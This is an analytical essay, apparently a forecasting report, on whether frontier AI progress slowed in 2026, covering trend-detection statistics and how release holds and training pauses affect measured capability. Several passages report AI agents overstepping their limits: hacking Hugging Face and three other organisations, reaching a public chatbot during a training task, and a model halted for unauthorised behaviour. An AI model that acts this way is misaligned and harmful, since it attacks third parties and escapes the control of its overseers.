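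With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the method needed almost as long to detect a fourfold speed-up as a doubling.

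The method also raises many false alarms. In simulated histories with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Ho and colleagues recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. On the real data up to 2025, it found a break in April 2024 and a 1.95-fold speed-up, just short of their twofold threshold.

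They did not test for slowdowns, but the arithmetic of a straight line gives a fair idea. If scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the slope is

*s* / √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)².

For *n* evenly spaced releases over *T* years, the sum under the root is *T*² × *n*(*n* + 1) / (12(*n* − 1)). In this example, *s* is 1.5 points, a little more than the 1.2 points of scatter around Epoch AI's line, and progress halves from 15 points a year to 7.5. The forecaster announces a slowdown only if unchanged progress would produce a new slope that low no more than 5% of the time.

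| Releases | Period | Standard error of the slope | Chance of detecting the halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months | 4.0 points a year | 59% |
| 8 | 6 months | 3.2 points a year | 75% |
| 4 | 12 months | 2.0 points a year | 98% |
| 8 | 12 months | 1.6 points a year | 99.9% |

The forecaster would miss a halving of the rate of progress about two times in five after six months and four releases, but almost never after a year and eight releases. Waiting helps more than extra releases do, since four releases spread over a year give a better estimate of the slope than eight in six months. Smaller changes take longer to detect. Even with eight releases over a year, a fall from 15 points a year to 12 is about as hard to detect as a halving is with four releases over six months.

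Ho and colleagues' figure of two to three months is compatible with this because a doubling of the slope is easier to detect than a halving. Doubling a slope of 15 points a year adds 15, while halving it removes only 7.5. Four releases in three months would give a slope error of about 8 points a year, so a doubling would be as visible after three months as a halving after six. Their method also allows a much higher false alarm rate than the 5% assumed here.

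These figures are optimistic. They assume that:

- the old rate is exactly 15
- the scatter is known and the errors are independent
- the forecaster knows when the change happened
- every release sets a record

The uncertainty in the old rate matters little, because the scatter around Epoch AI's line implies a standard error of only about 0.6 points a year. Not knowing when a slowdown began is a more serious problem, because someone who searches for the most suspicious starting point will find apparent slowdowns much more often than 5% of the time. Estimating the scatter from only four scores would also make the six-month test nearly worthless. And when progress slows, fewer models beat the old best, so a chart of records has fewer points just when the forecaster needs more. Including the main releases that fail to set a record, as Epoch AI did in one version of its study, partly solves this.

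A forecaster could have raised this kind of false alarm in 2025. Four models set ECI records between April and October of that year (o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro), and a line fitted through their scores rises by 7.7 points a year, about half the usual rate. Epoch AI's older scores, from the analysis that ended in December 2025, give almost the same slope, 7.5, so later revisions did not create the dip. Five more models set records by late April 2026, and the slope over the full year was 14.3. This is an extreme example, because those four models are the slowest of the ten runs of four consecutive records in the data. But a forecaster who tests the trend after every release will eventually test it when the slowest run is the most recent data.

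### Where the frontier is now

The summer of 2026 could have produced another false alarm. When Epoch AI downloaded the data for its current line on 1 September, Claude Fable 5 had held the record for twelve weeks, the longest wait for a new record since early 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, had scored about a point lower. The line had risen to 165.2, so the public frontier was 2.7 points, or about ten weeks of progress, behind it. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later and put the frontier back above the line.

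The simplest way to check whether GPT-6 Astra is on trend is to start from GPT-5, which scored 150 on 7 August 2025, and add 14 to 15 points a year. This predicts 165.0 to 166.1 for 3 September 2026, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 was one to two points ahead. GPT-5 is a good starting point because it lies almost exactly on Epoch AI's line. GPT-5 Pro, released two months later, lies 2.2 points below the line. Starting from GPT-5 Pro at 14 points a year would predict 163.0 and make GPT-6 Astra look 4 points ahead.

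OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its reported ECI score of 174 is unconfirmed, and Epoch AI's trend data predate the model.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 3 September 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
| ECI score | 167 | 174 (unconfirmed) |
| Prediction from GPT-5 at 14 to 15 points a year | 165.0–166.1 | 167.9–169.2 |
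| Epoch AI's line | 165.3 | 168.2 |
| Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval | 162.0–170.8 | 164.6–174.3 |

The prediction interval is the range in which a new record-setter should fall if the trend continues. It allows for errors in the scores and for the scatter of models around the line. GPT-6 Astra is well inside it. A score of 174 would be only just inside, 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. The frontier would then have gained 7 points in eleven weeks, or 34 points a year, but two scores so close together are very weak evidence about the rate, for the same reason that the four scores of 2025 were misleading. A score of 174 would still be strong evidence against a slowdown up to November.

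OpenAI's own results can't confirm the figure. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and 9 on a test of scientific work. Near the middle of a benchmark's range, a gain of 5.2 percentage points corresponds to about 1 ECI point if the benchmark is as steep as the invented one in the previous section, and about 5 if it is as shallow as WinoGrande.

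Other new models may also have moved the frontier. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, with a score of 65. That index uses its own scale, so we can't use the score to place either model on Epoch AI's line.

Without the unconfirmed 174, the evidence still shows no slowdown. If 167 were still the best public score on 3 December, the frontier would be 1.8 points below the line, a smaller gap than the one GPT-6 Astra closed in September.

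## Sorting release delays by cause

The public frontier can fall behind its trend line because no company has a better model, or because a company has one and is withholding it. A forecaster can't distinguish the two from scores alone, so they also have to ask why each model was delayed. The delays of 2026 had several causes: weak results, fear of misuse or of the model's own behaviour, government action, infrastructure problems, and decisions to pause training.

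OpenAI and Anthropic chose many of the delays themselves, several of them after a summer of security incidents. In July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the systems of the startup Hugging Face, and Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that both companies paused some training. On 30 November, Anthropic published Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, essays that deal partly with each company's own delays.

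Press reports add some dates and reasons. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered the launch of Anthropic's Mythos models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted Amodei on the current release hold. InfoCom's Greek article *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relayed TechCrunch's account of OpenAI's pause.

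| Model or training | Type of delay | Planned date | What happened | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Release hold | None given | Internal use in February, limited release in April, restricted public version on 9 June | Skill at getting round cyber defences | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release hold, then cancellation | October | OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour | KTVU |
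| New frontier Claude models | Release hold | None given | Still on hold on 30 November | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Johnson |
| Unreleased Claude models | Training pause | Already under way | Several weeks in summer | Two security incidents | Nolan |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Training pause | Already under way | Two weeks in August | Safety work after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's announcement of 18 August |
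| OpenAI's most capable models | Training pause | Already under way | 20 September to 1 October | Work on safety and security | InfoCom |
| Next Claude pretraining run | Training pause | November | January at the earliest | Security of the weights, and alignment | WPXI |

### Weak results

When a company keeps back a model because it did badly in tests, the company has tried to make progress and got less than it wanted. This is some evidence of a slowdown at that company. Its strength depends on how often such a delay would happen if progress were slowing and how often it would happen anyway:

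odds of a slowdown after the delay = odds before × P(delay | slowing) / P(delay | on trend).

In an invented example, a company on trend has a 10% chance of shelving a model for weak results in any half-year, because training runs sometimes go wrong, while a company whose progress is slowing has a 30% chance. A forecaster who thought a slowdown was 20% likely should raise that estimate to 43% when the company shelves a model for weak results.

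Meta's Avocado and Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro are the cases from 2026. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro but then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis' coding agent index. Another, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the same firm's general index until Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it. Google would probably not have returned to the top so quickly if its progress had slowed for good, so one disappointing model is a better explanation for why it shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro.

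Meta then released Muse Spark in April. Even if Avocado was a serious setback for Meta, it may not have affected the frontier, which depends only on the best model from any company. Weak results are much stronger evidence of a general slowdown when they come from the company that holds the record, or from several leading companies at once.

A model can be on its maker's past trend and still look weak because competitors have sped up. If the company then delays it for commercial reasons, the delay is evidence of fast progress elsewhere. A forecaster would want to know that the model fell short of the company's own earlier rate of improvement before counting the delay as evidence of a slowdown.

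### Holds on strong models

Companies worry more about misuse as models become more capable, so they are probably more likely to hold back dangerous models when progress is fast. Suppose a company on trend has a 10% chance of holding back a strong model in a given half-year, and a company whose progress is slowing has a 5% chance. After seeing a model held back, the forecaster who began at 20% should lower the probability of a slowdown to 11%. If companies would hold models back equally often in both cases, for example because regulators or customers had become more nervous, the hold doesn't change the probability of a slowdown.

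Claude Mythos is the clearest example. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic revealed Mythos in April and kept models of that class from the public, partly because, it said, Mythos was extremely good at bypassing cybersecurity defences. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

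Counting from February overstates the length of the hold, because Anthropic's staff then had only an early version of the model. Some of the 15 weeks before the public release on 9 June went into finishing and testing it, which Anthropic would have had to do anyway. The hold lasted nine weeks if counted from 7 April, when Anthropic published the system card.

Claude Fable 5, the public version released in June, set a new ECI record. This is imperfect evidence that Mythos Preview was as strong as Anthropic had claimed, because Fable 5 was its successor and Anthropic may have improved the model in the meantime. But it is hard to believe that Anthropic was hiding a weak model in April if it could release a record-setting one in June.

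GPT-6.1 Astra is a more doubtful case. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release it in October. According to KTVU, OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a worse product, and fixing it may take more training. A delay attributed to safety can therefore also reflect a kind of weak result. Eight days before halting the rollout, OpenAI had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which may have made an October release harder.

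Because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, outsiders can't check its capability as they could with Mythos. OpenAI launched the improved GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the halt, so it was evidently still making progress, but that doesn't show how good GPT-6.1 was. The cancellation is best treated as little evidence either way.

The reason for Anthropic's current hold is clearer, but its scope is less clear. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that the company paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful use. Yet Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also notes that updates to both model families have continued.

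The hold must therefore have started after those releases or applied only to other models. Amodei says only that it was recent and that it delayed "some model launches". METR's Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 may be among the models on hold, but one of them could equally be Fable 5.2, which came out four days after METR published its assessment.

News reports have merged the release hold with the postponed training run. Johnson describes a six-week delay to the public release of Anthropic's latest model. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) also mentions a release, but the article describes a delay in training. Amodei gave the six-week figure only for pretraining a model that does not exist yet. The release hold affects existing models and will last until the classifiers improve. A forecaster who recorded both delays as "next Claude, six weeks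 late" would get the length of the hold wrong and misclassify the training delay as a release delay.

Amodei also mentions a delay to internal use, in which Anthropic limited its staff's access to one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Unlike an ordinary release hold, this delay could slow the development of later models if staff would otherwise have used the model for research.

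Some unreleased models are not late. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's discussion of the company's August 2026 report, suggests several reasons why Anthropic might not have released Model 2, including that it could be too dangerous or specialised for internal work. In the second case, Anthropic may never have planned to release it, so a forecaster should not count Model 2 as a hold just because customers can't use it.

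### Government action and infrastructure

Government action delayed GPT-5.6 and led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Such decisions depend on law and politics as well as on the model, so they are poor evidence about capability. They are not evidence that a model is weak, since a government has little reason to stop a model that can't do anything new.

A suspension also leaves the measured frontier unchanged, because a model's score still counts after customers lose access. Suspended models therefore belong in a measure of technical progress, though not in a measure of what people can do with AI today. The delay to GPT-5.6 probably had little effect on the measured frontier either, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about as high as GPT-5.5 Pro had in April.

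Infrastructure caused the delay at xAI, and this kind of delay can hold back either release or training. If a company has finished a model but lacks the chips to serve it to customers, the delay works like a release hold. If a data centre opens late and training starts late as a result, the company's capability falls behind schedule as it would in a training pause, although nobody chose to stop. Other companies may face the same shortage of chips or power, so an infrastructure delay at one company is a reason to look for similar problems elsewhere.

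### Training pauses

Forecasters need to count training pauses separately from release holds, because only the pauses can leave a company's best internal models behind their old trend.

Anyone judging the trend also needs to separate training pauses from weak results. A pause for safety reasons may slow progress, but it isn't a sign that the company's methods have stopped working, and the company can return to its old rate when it resumes training. A company with weak results doesn't have that option, because it was already trying to go faster.

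The pauses of 2026 differed in scope, so the word "pause" can mean that a company stopped nearly all of its work or only one part of it. OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning intended for deployment and lasted two weeks, though the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The pause that began on 20 September was broader, covering training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. Nolan's September article describes Anthropic's summer pause as a pause in training unreleased models, but according to Anthropic's own post, it applied only to higher-risk reinforcement learning environments.

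Anthropic's current delay affects pretraining only. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had moved the run "by at least six weeks, from November to January". If the delay is exactly six weeks, Anthropic had planned to start on or after 20 November. If it had planned to start on 1 November, the delay will be at least eight and a half weeks. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

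In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asks whether the pause is meaningful. Anthropic may just have finished pretraining some models and be using its chips for post-training, as it would at that point in any development cycle. Post-training can also raise capability, so the company could lose much less than six weeks of progress. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to publish how it used its chips between November and January.

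A short pause is a one-time delay, but repeated pauses can add up to a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed four training pauses between August and November. If a company stopped all training for two weeks in every ten, it would permanently lose a fifth of its training time. A forecaster who treated each pause as an isolated event would repeatedly overestimate how fast the company would progress.

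### Whether to believe the stated reason

Nearly all of these explanations come from the companies, which have reasons to prefer some to others. A company that says its model is too dangerous to release suggests that the product is strong and the company is responsible. An admission of weak results is more believable than a claim of danger because a company gains little by inventing one.

People have suspected this motive since at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 language model because of possible misuse. Some researchers called the decision a wise precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder. OpenAI released the full model that November, after the harms it had feared did not appear. But a company can exaggerate a model's danger without hiding a failure. OpenAI had also cited remarkable progress in text generation, which critics could accept while still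 doubting the company's motives.

Tech Trenches raises similar doubts about Anthropic's postponed pretraining run. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. A company could announce a delay from a date it never expected to meet, and outsiders couldn't tell.

The announcement also came at a convenient time, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Nolan's November article reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, and WPXI reports that they closed 15.9% higher. Tech Trenches concedes that the essay may not explain the rise. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, so index funds had to buy the shares anyway.

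Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The company listed this under risk factors and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Five weeks later, Amodei presented the same decision to the public as an example of responsible behaviour.

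Tech Trenches sees this as one fact presented in two ways to suit two audiences. Still, the prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real. Companies list many risks that may never happen, but Anthropic stated this decision as a fact, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is why Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. The filing also predates November, so Anthropic did not make up the delay after missing its planned start. The two accounts broadly agree on the reason, which is the security of the weights, although Amodei also cited alignment.

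Anthropic has also reassigned many employees, which it would have little reason to do if the delay were only for show. According to Axios, it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work over the summer, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Nolan's November article adds that dozens of technical staff had moved indefinitely to alignment, security and related work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and that more than 100 others from the teams that build models were due to follow. These figures also come from Anthropic, but if they were false, that would be hard to keep secret with so many people's jobs involved.

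Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), published before he announced any delay to pretraining, says that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on risks can keep up. The later decision to delay is consistent with that argument, but a company that wanted credit for following its own advice would also delay, so the essay is weaker evidence than the prospectus.

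Outside evaluators could eventually make such claims easier to check. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept its promise of such access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. To verify a training delay, an evaluator would need to see the company's schedule and chip use as well as its models.

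OpenAI's explanation for its September pause may be incomplete. According to InfoCom, OpenAI presents the pause as a choice it made for safety despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. TechCrunch links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Both accounts can be true, but if OpenAI stopped mainly because its controls had failed, it may have to stop again whenever they fail, regardless of how cautious its managers are.

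Anthropic told TechCrunch that its pretraining delay was unrelated to any security incident. Nolan's November article mentions rumours that the company had found ways to defeat encryption with AI, but Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts thought them exaggerated. If true, the rumours would suggest that Anthropic's models were unusually strong, so they don't support the idea of a slowdown.

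Whether the delay conceals weak results matters more for judging the trend than whether Anthropic acted from principle. Most of the sceptics' points don't imply weak results. If the postponement was an ordinary gap between training runs, progress is on schedule. If it was partly for publicity, the company may still have expected the postponed run to succeed. METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up also makes hidden failure unlikely up to October, though it can't rule out problems with the next run.

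Concealment is harder to rule out at a company that no outsider has assessed. In the invented example, suppose that companies describe a third of their weak results as safety holds. The chance of an announced safety hold is then 13.3% if progress is on trend (10% real holds plus 3.3% disguised weak results) and 15% if it is slowing (5% plus 10%). The forecaster who began with a 20% probability of a slowdown should raise it only to 22%. Even with that much dishonesty, an announced safety hold is close to neutral evidence, whereas an admitted weak result still raises the probability to 43%.

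## Calculating what a delay does to the measured trend and to progress itself

A forecaster who knows whether a company delayed a model's release or its training can estimate how far the delay should move the public trend line and how much it reduced capability growth.

### When the release lag grows

Suppose that a company's models improve at a steady rate *b*, measured by the date training ends. A model that finishes training at time *s* has the score

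*C* = *C*₀ + *b* × *s*.

The company releases the model after a lag, which starts at *L*₀ and grows by *g* months for every month that passes between training dates. The release date is therefore

*t* = *s* + *L*₀ + *g* × *s* = *L*₀ + (1 + *g*) × *s*.

Solving this for *s* and putting the result into the first equation gives

*C* = *C*₀ + *b* × (*t* − *L*₀) / (1 + *g*).

The slope by release date is *b* / (1 + *g*).

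For example, suppose *b* is 15 points a year and the lag grows from one month to four over twelve months of training dates, so *g* is 3/12, or 0.25. The public slope is then 15 / 1.25 = 12 points a year, which looks like a 20% slowdown. The first model finishes training in month 0 and comes out in month 1, and the last finishes in month 12 and comes out in month 16, so the public sees twelve months of progress spread over fifteen.

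With a constant lag, *g* is zero and the public slope is *b*. If the lag falls from four months to one over the same period, *g* is −0.25 and the public slope is 20 points a year, so progress appears to accelerate.

A lag can't fall below zero, so a company that normally takes six weeks to release a model can gain at most six weeks of apparent progress by hurrying. A growing lag could halve the public slope only if *g* were 1, and after a year the company would be holding models for twelve months longer than before. Growing lags can therefore explain a modest dip in the public trend, but they are unlikely to explain a halving that lasts a year. Once the lag stops growing, the slope returns to *b*. In the example above, the line stays 3.75 points lower than it would have been, which is three months of progress.

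Lags also vary between models. At 15 points a year, a model released a month later than usual falls 1.25 points below the line, about as much as the typical scatter around Epoch AI's line. Some of that scatter must come from errors in the scores, so the lags of record-setting models may have varied little since 2024. But the scatter would also stay small if companies held back their strongest models for longest. If Claude Mythos Preview was already as good as its successor, Claude Fable 5, it was about 3 points above the line when Anthropic published its system card on 7 April. By the time Fable 5 came out in June, the line had risen almost to that level.

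The same algebra describes a real slowdown if the growing interval comes before the end of training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger training projects take longer to go from start to product, and that this will slow the growth of compute. A forecaster who counted those extra months as release lag would wrongly conclude that the laboratories already had better unreleased models.

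### The size of a single delay

At 15 points a year, the main delays of 2026 could lower the trend by at most these amounts:

| Delay | Length | Most it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause from 20 September | 11 days | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI's pause in August | 2 weeks | 0.6 points |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining run | At least 6 weeks | 1.7 points |
| Anthropic's hold on Mythos, from 7 April | 9 weeks | 2.6 points |

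All of these are smaller than the error in a single ECI score, since Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the record-setting models of spring 2026 are about ±3 points.

Even an average of several scores may not reveal a delay. Suppose that every company fell permanently six weeks behind, and that the next four records came out over the first half of 2027. Their average would be 1.7 points below the old line. That average would have an error of about 0.6 points, and the old line, extended so far beyond its data, would have an error of about 1 point. The combined standard error would be about 1.2 points, so the shortfall would be only about one and a half times the error, and chance alone can easily produce a shortfall of that size.

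### Rivals and cancelled models

One company's delay can lower the public frontier by no more than the withheld model's lead over the best public model.

The Mythos hold shows how quickly that lead can shrink. If Anthropic had released a model as good as Fable 5 on 7 April, the public frontier would have been 162.5 instead of 158.6, a difference of 3.9 points. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7 and reduced the difference to 0.8 points. The difference stayed at 0.8 for the remaining 47 days of the hold.

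Holding Fable 5 back from the public for nine weeks had an even smaller effect on the fitted trend. Moving its score to 7 April, and removing GPT-5.5 Pro because it would not then have set a record, raises the rate since September 2024 from 14.2 points a year to 14.3.

Delays at OpenAI would probably affect the public frontier more than delays at Google or Anthropic, since OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records on Epoch AI's current line, while Google set two and Anthropic one. Rivals' releases also make up for less of a delay's effect when several companies hold models back at once, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026.

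A cancelled model never gets a score. If OpenAI had cancelled its GPT-5.5 models, the frontier would have stayed at 158.6 until Fable 5 was released, and the fitted rate would be 13.8 points a year instead of 14.2. That is a bigger change than the Mythos hold caused, even though Fable 5 would have brought the frontier to its actual level within seven weeks.

The reason for a cancellation determines which way it biases the data. A model dropped for weak results would probably not have set a record, so its absence doesn't affect a chart of record scores. But a chart of every main release would be missing a disappointing score, which makes the company's progress look steadier than it was. Dropping a strong model because it is too dangerous removes a high score from both charts.

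### How the four kinds of data treat a gap

Epoch AI's four ways of preparing its data respond differently to a long wait for a new record.

| Data | Gap between two records | Gap that is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models only | No data points | Fit does not change |
| Main numbered releases from three companies | Models below the record still count | Weaker releases can lower the slope |
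| Best score available on each day | Flat stretch | Every day lowers the slope a little |
| Straight lines between records | Steady climb | No new data until the next record |

A line fitted only to records keeps the same slope until someone sets a new record, so it can't reflect a gap between records while the gap is happening. The last method also hides past gaps by filling them with progress that the public could not use at the time. This is reasonable for estimating a long-run rate but unsuitable for spotting a stall.

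The trend in the daily best score does respond to a delay, but slowly. Epoch AI's scores from September 2024 to 9 June 2026 give a rate of 14.7 points a year. Extending the data to 1 September adds twelve weeks without a record but lowers the rate only to 14.5, because those weeks are a small part of two years of data. Testing the length of a current gap directly is a better way to judge whether it is unusual.

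### How long a silence is suspicious

The simplest test assumes that records arrive at random, with the same chance of a new one every week. If half of all records fall within *m* weeks, the chance that a record lasts at least *T* weeks is

*P* = (1/2)^(*T*/*m*).

With *m* at seven weeks, a record has a 30% chance of lasting twelve weeks and a 14% chance of lasting twenty, so twenty weeks without a new record would be unusual but not alarming.

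The 14% applies to one gap that the forecaster chose beforehand. The chance that at least one of five successive records lasts twenty weeks is about half.

Real releases are also much more regular than this test assumes. The twelve gaps between the thirteen records on Epoch AI's line have a median of 52 days and a mean of 53. If records arrived at random, the median would be 69% of the mean, and the standard deviation would equal the mean. The actual standard deviation is about 26 days. The longest gap lasted 104 days, from December 2024 to March 2025.

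The chance of twenty silent weeks depends heavily on how the forecaster allows for this:

| Assumption about records | Chance of at least 20 weeks without one |
|---|---|
| Random, with a median gap of 7 weeks | 14% |
| Random, with the actual mean gap of 53 days | 7% |
| As regular as the twelve actual gaps | Under 1% |

The last row uses a gamma distribution, a common model of waiting times, with the same mean and spread as the real gaps. Twelve gaps are too few to establish the distribution's shape, especially for waits longer than any so far, so the figure is very rough.

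Companies have good reasons to release models at regular intervals, which makes a long gap between releases more surprising. They plan releases months ahead, and a company that has lost the lead has an incentive to release its next model soon. Releases also cluster, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February 2026. A shared cause, such as a wave of security incidents or a new law, can delay several companies together, which makes a long gap less surprising.

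How strongly a gap between records suggests a slowdown depends on how much more likely the gap would be if progress had slowed. Suppose the pace of progress has halved, so records come half as often. If records arrive at random, the chance of twenty weeks without one rises from 14% to 37%, and a forecaster who began with a 20% probability of a slowdown should raise it to 40%. If records arrive as regularly as they actually have, the forecaster should raise it to nearly 90%. But if the leading companies are known to be withholding finished models, the gap is to be expected even on the old trend, and the probability should stay close to 20%.

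### What a release hold costs

Delaying a release does not by itself stop research, since companies often use new models in their own work before releasing them, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop about automated AI research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also does not count longer release delays as slowing AI.

A long hold could still slow research by reducing the money available for chips and staff. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win over its customers, investors and best researchers. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead at many points. But a company that holds back one model still earns from its older ones, and investors fund much of the industry's spending years ahead,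 so a hold of a few weeks is unlikely to change the size of the next training run.

The company also loses feedback from users. This may matter little in coding, where software can check the results. *AI Takeoff* (2026), ronbodkin's blog post on what might limit automated research, quotes Tom Reed's argument that the data needed for superintelligence in most other fields will come only from using AI throughout the economy. ronbodkin's own model includes a similar bottleneck, which is how quickly AI gets better at judging the real value of research. If this skill improves as fast as AI's other research judgement, the model forecasts AI that outperforms top experts in June 2027. If it improves only a sixth as fast, the forecast moves to February 2029. The post doesn't model release holds, and an early release to selected partners would preserve some of the feedback, so these forecasts are a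 reason to check whether lost feedback slows progress rather than an estimate of how much it could.

Holds can also slow companies that learn from released models. ChinaTalk puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely, which they do partly by training on the outputs of American models. If American companies held every model for an extra six months, Chinese ones would have older models to learn from. This would barely affect the public frontier, because no Chinese model has set a record there since September 2024, but it could flatten a trend fitted to Chinese or open models.

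### What a training pause costs

If a company stops all work for *d* weeks, it loses *d* weeks of progress. Usually it stops only part of the work. If a share *r* of normal progress continues, it loses *d* × (1 − *r*) weeks. For example, a company that pauses for six weeks while half of normal progress continues loses three weeks of progress, or about 0.9 ECI points.

During a delay to pretraining, researchers can continue post-training and test new methods in smaller experiments. The run may then begin with better algorithms and more chips than it would have had in November. Anthropic's transfer of staff to security work would make *r* smaller.

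Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used the group's model of AI development to estimate how much the six-week pretraining delay would slow progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, or about 6% of the pause. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate assumes that the rest of Anthropic's research continues. If researchers learn things from large runs that they can't learn from small experiments, the real delay could be several times longer, though still much less than six weeks.

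A company may recover some of the progress it loses during a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that rules limiting training compute are followed by rapid progress only if the limit ends suddenly and progress can largely return to where it would have been. A short pause at one company probably meets the first condition, since the company still has its chips when the pause ends. The second is harder to meet. A larger training run can make up for missing compute, but staff can't study, post-train or do research with a model before it exists, and they have to do those steps in sequence. Any catching up would look like acceleration on a chart, so the first scores after a pause are a poor guide to the new rate of progress.

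A lasting fall in compute growth slows progress much more than a short pause does. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models METR's time horizon as the product of compute and algorithms, and assumes that algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. Since compute and the time horizon have both grown at constant rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. The paper calls its assumption about algorithms contestable, because that assumption rules out software alone rapidly accelerating progress. In this model, a six-week pause causes no lasting slowdown as long as the company's supply of chips keeps growing as before.

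### Waiting periods

Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. This wait does not directly affect release or training. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, according to Tech Trenches. Amodei has also proposed a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days and letting an agency extend that period substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may extend its own wait over time.

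The delay is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Research continues during the wait, but with the previous model, so the progress lost depends on how much better the new model is at speeding up research.

Let *v*₀ be the speed of research with the old model and *v*₁ the speed with the new one, where a speed of 1 means research without AI. A wait of *w* days loses (*v*₁ − *v*₀) × *w* days' worth of unaided research. The company then needs

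*w* × (1 − *v*₀/*v*₁)

days at the new speed to make up the loss.

This example assumes that research runs at 1.7 times its unaided speed with the old model and 2.0 times with the new one. These speeds are plausible for late 2026, since Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. In 14 days, researchers would do 23.8 days' worth of unaided research with the old model and 28 with the new one. The 4.2-day difference takes 2.1 days to make up at a speed of 2.0, so a two-week wait delays the next model by about two days.

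The cost grows when each model improves research by more:

| Speed with old model | Speed with new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 days | 9 days | 14 days |
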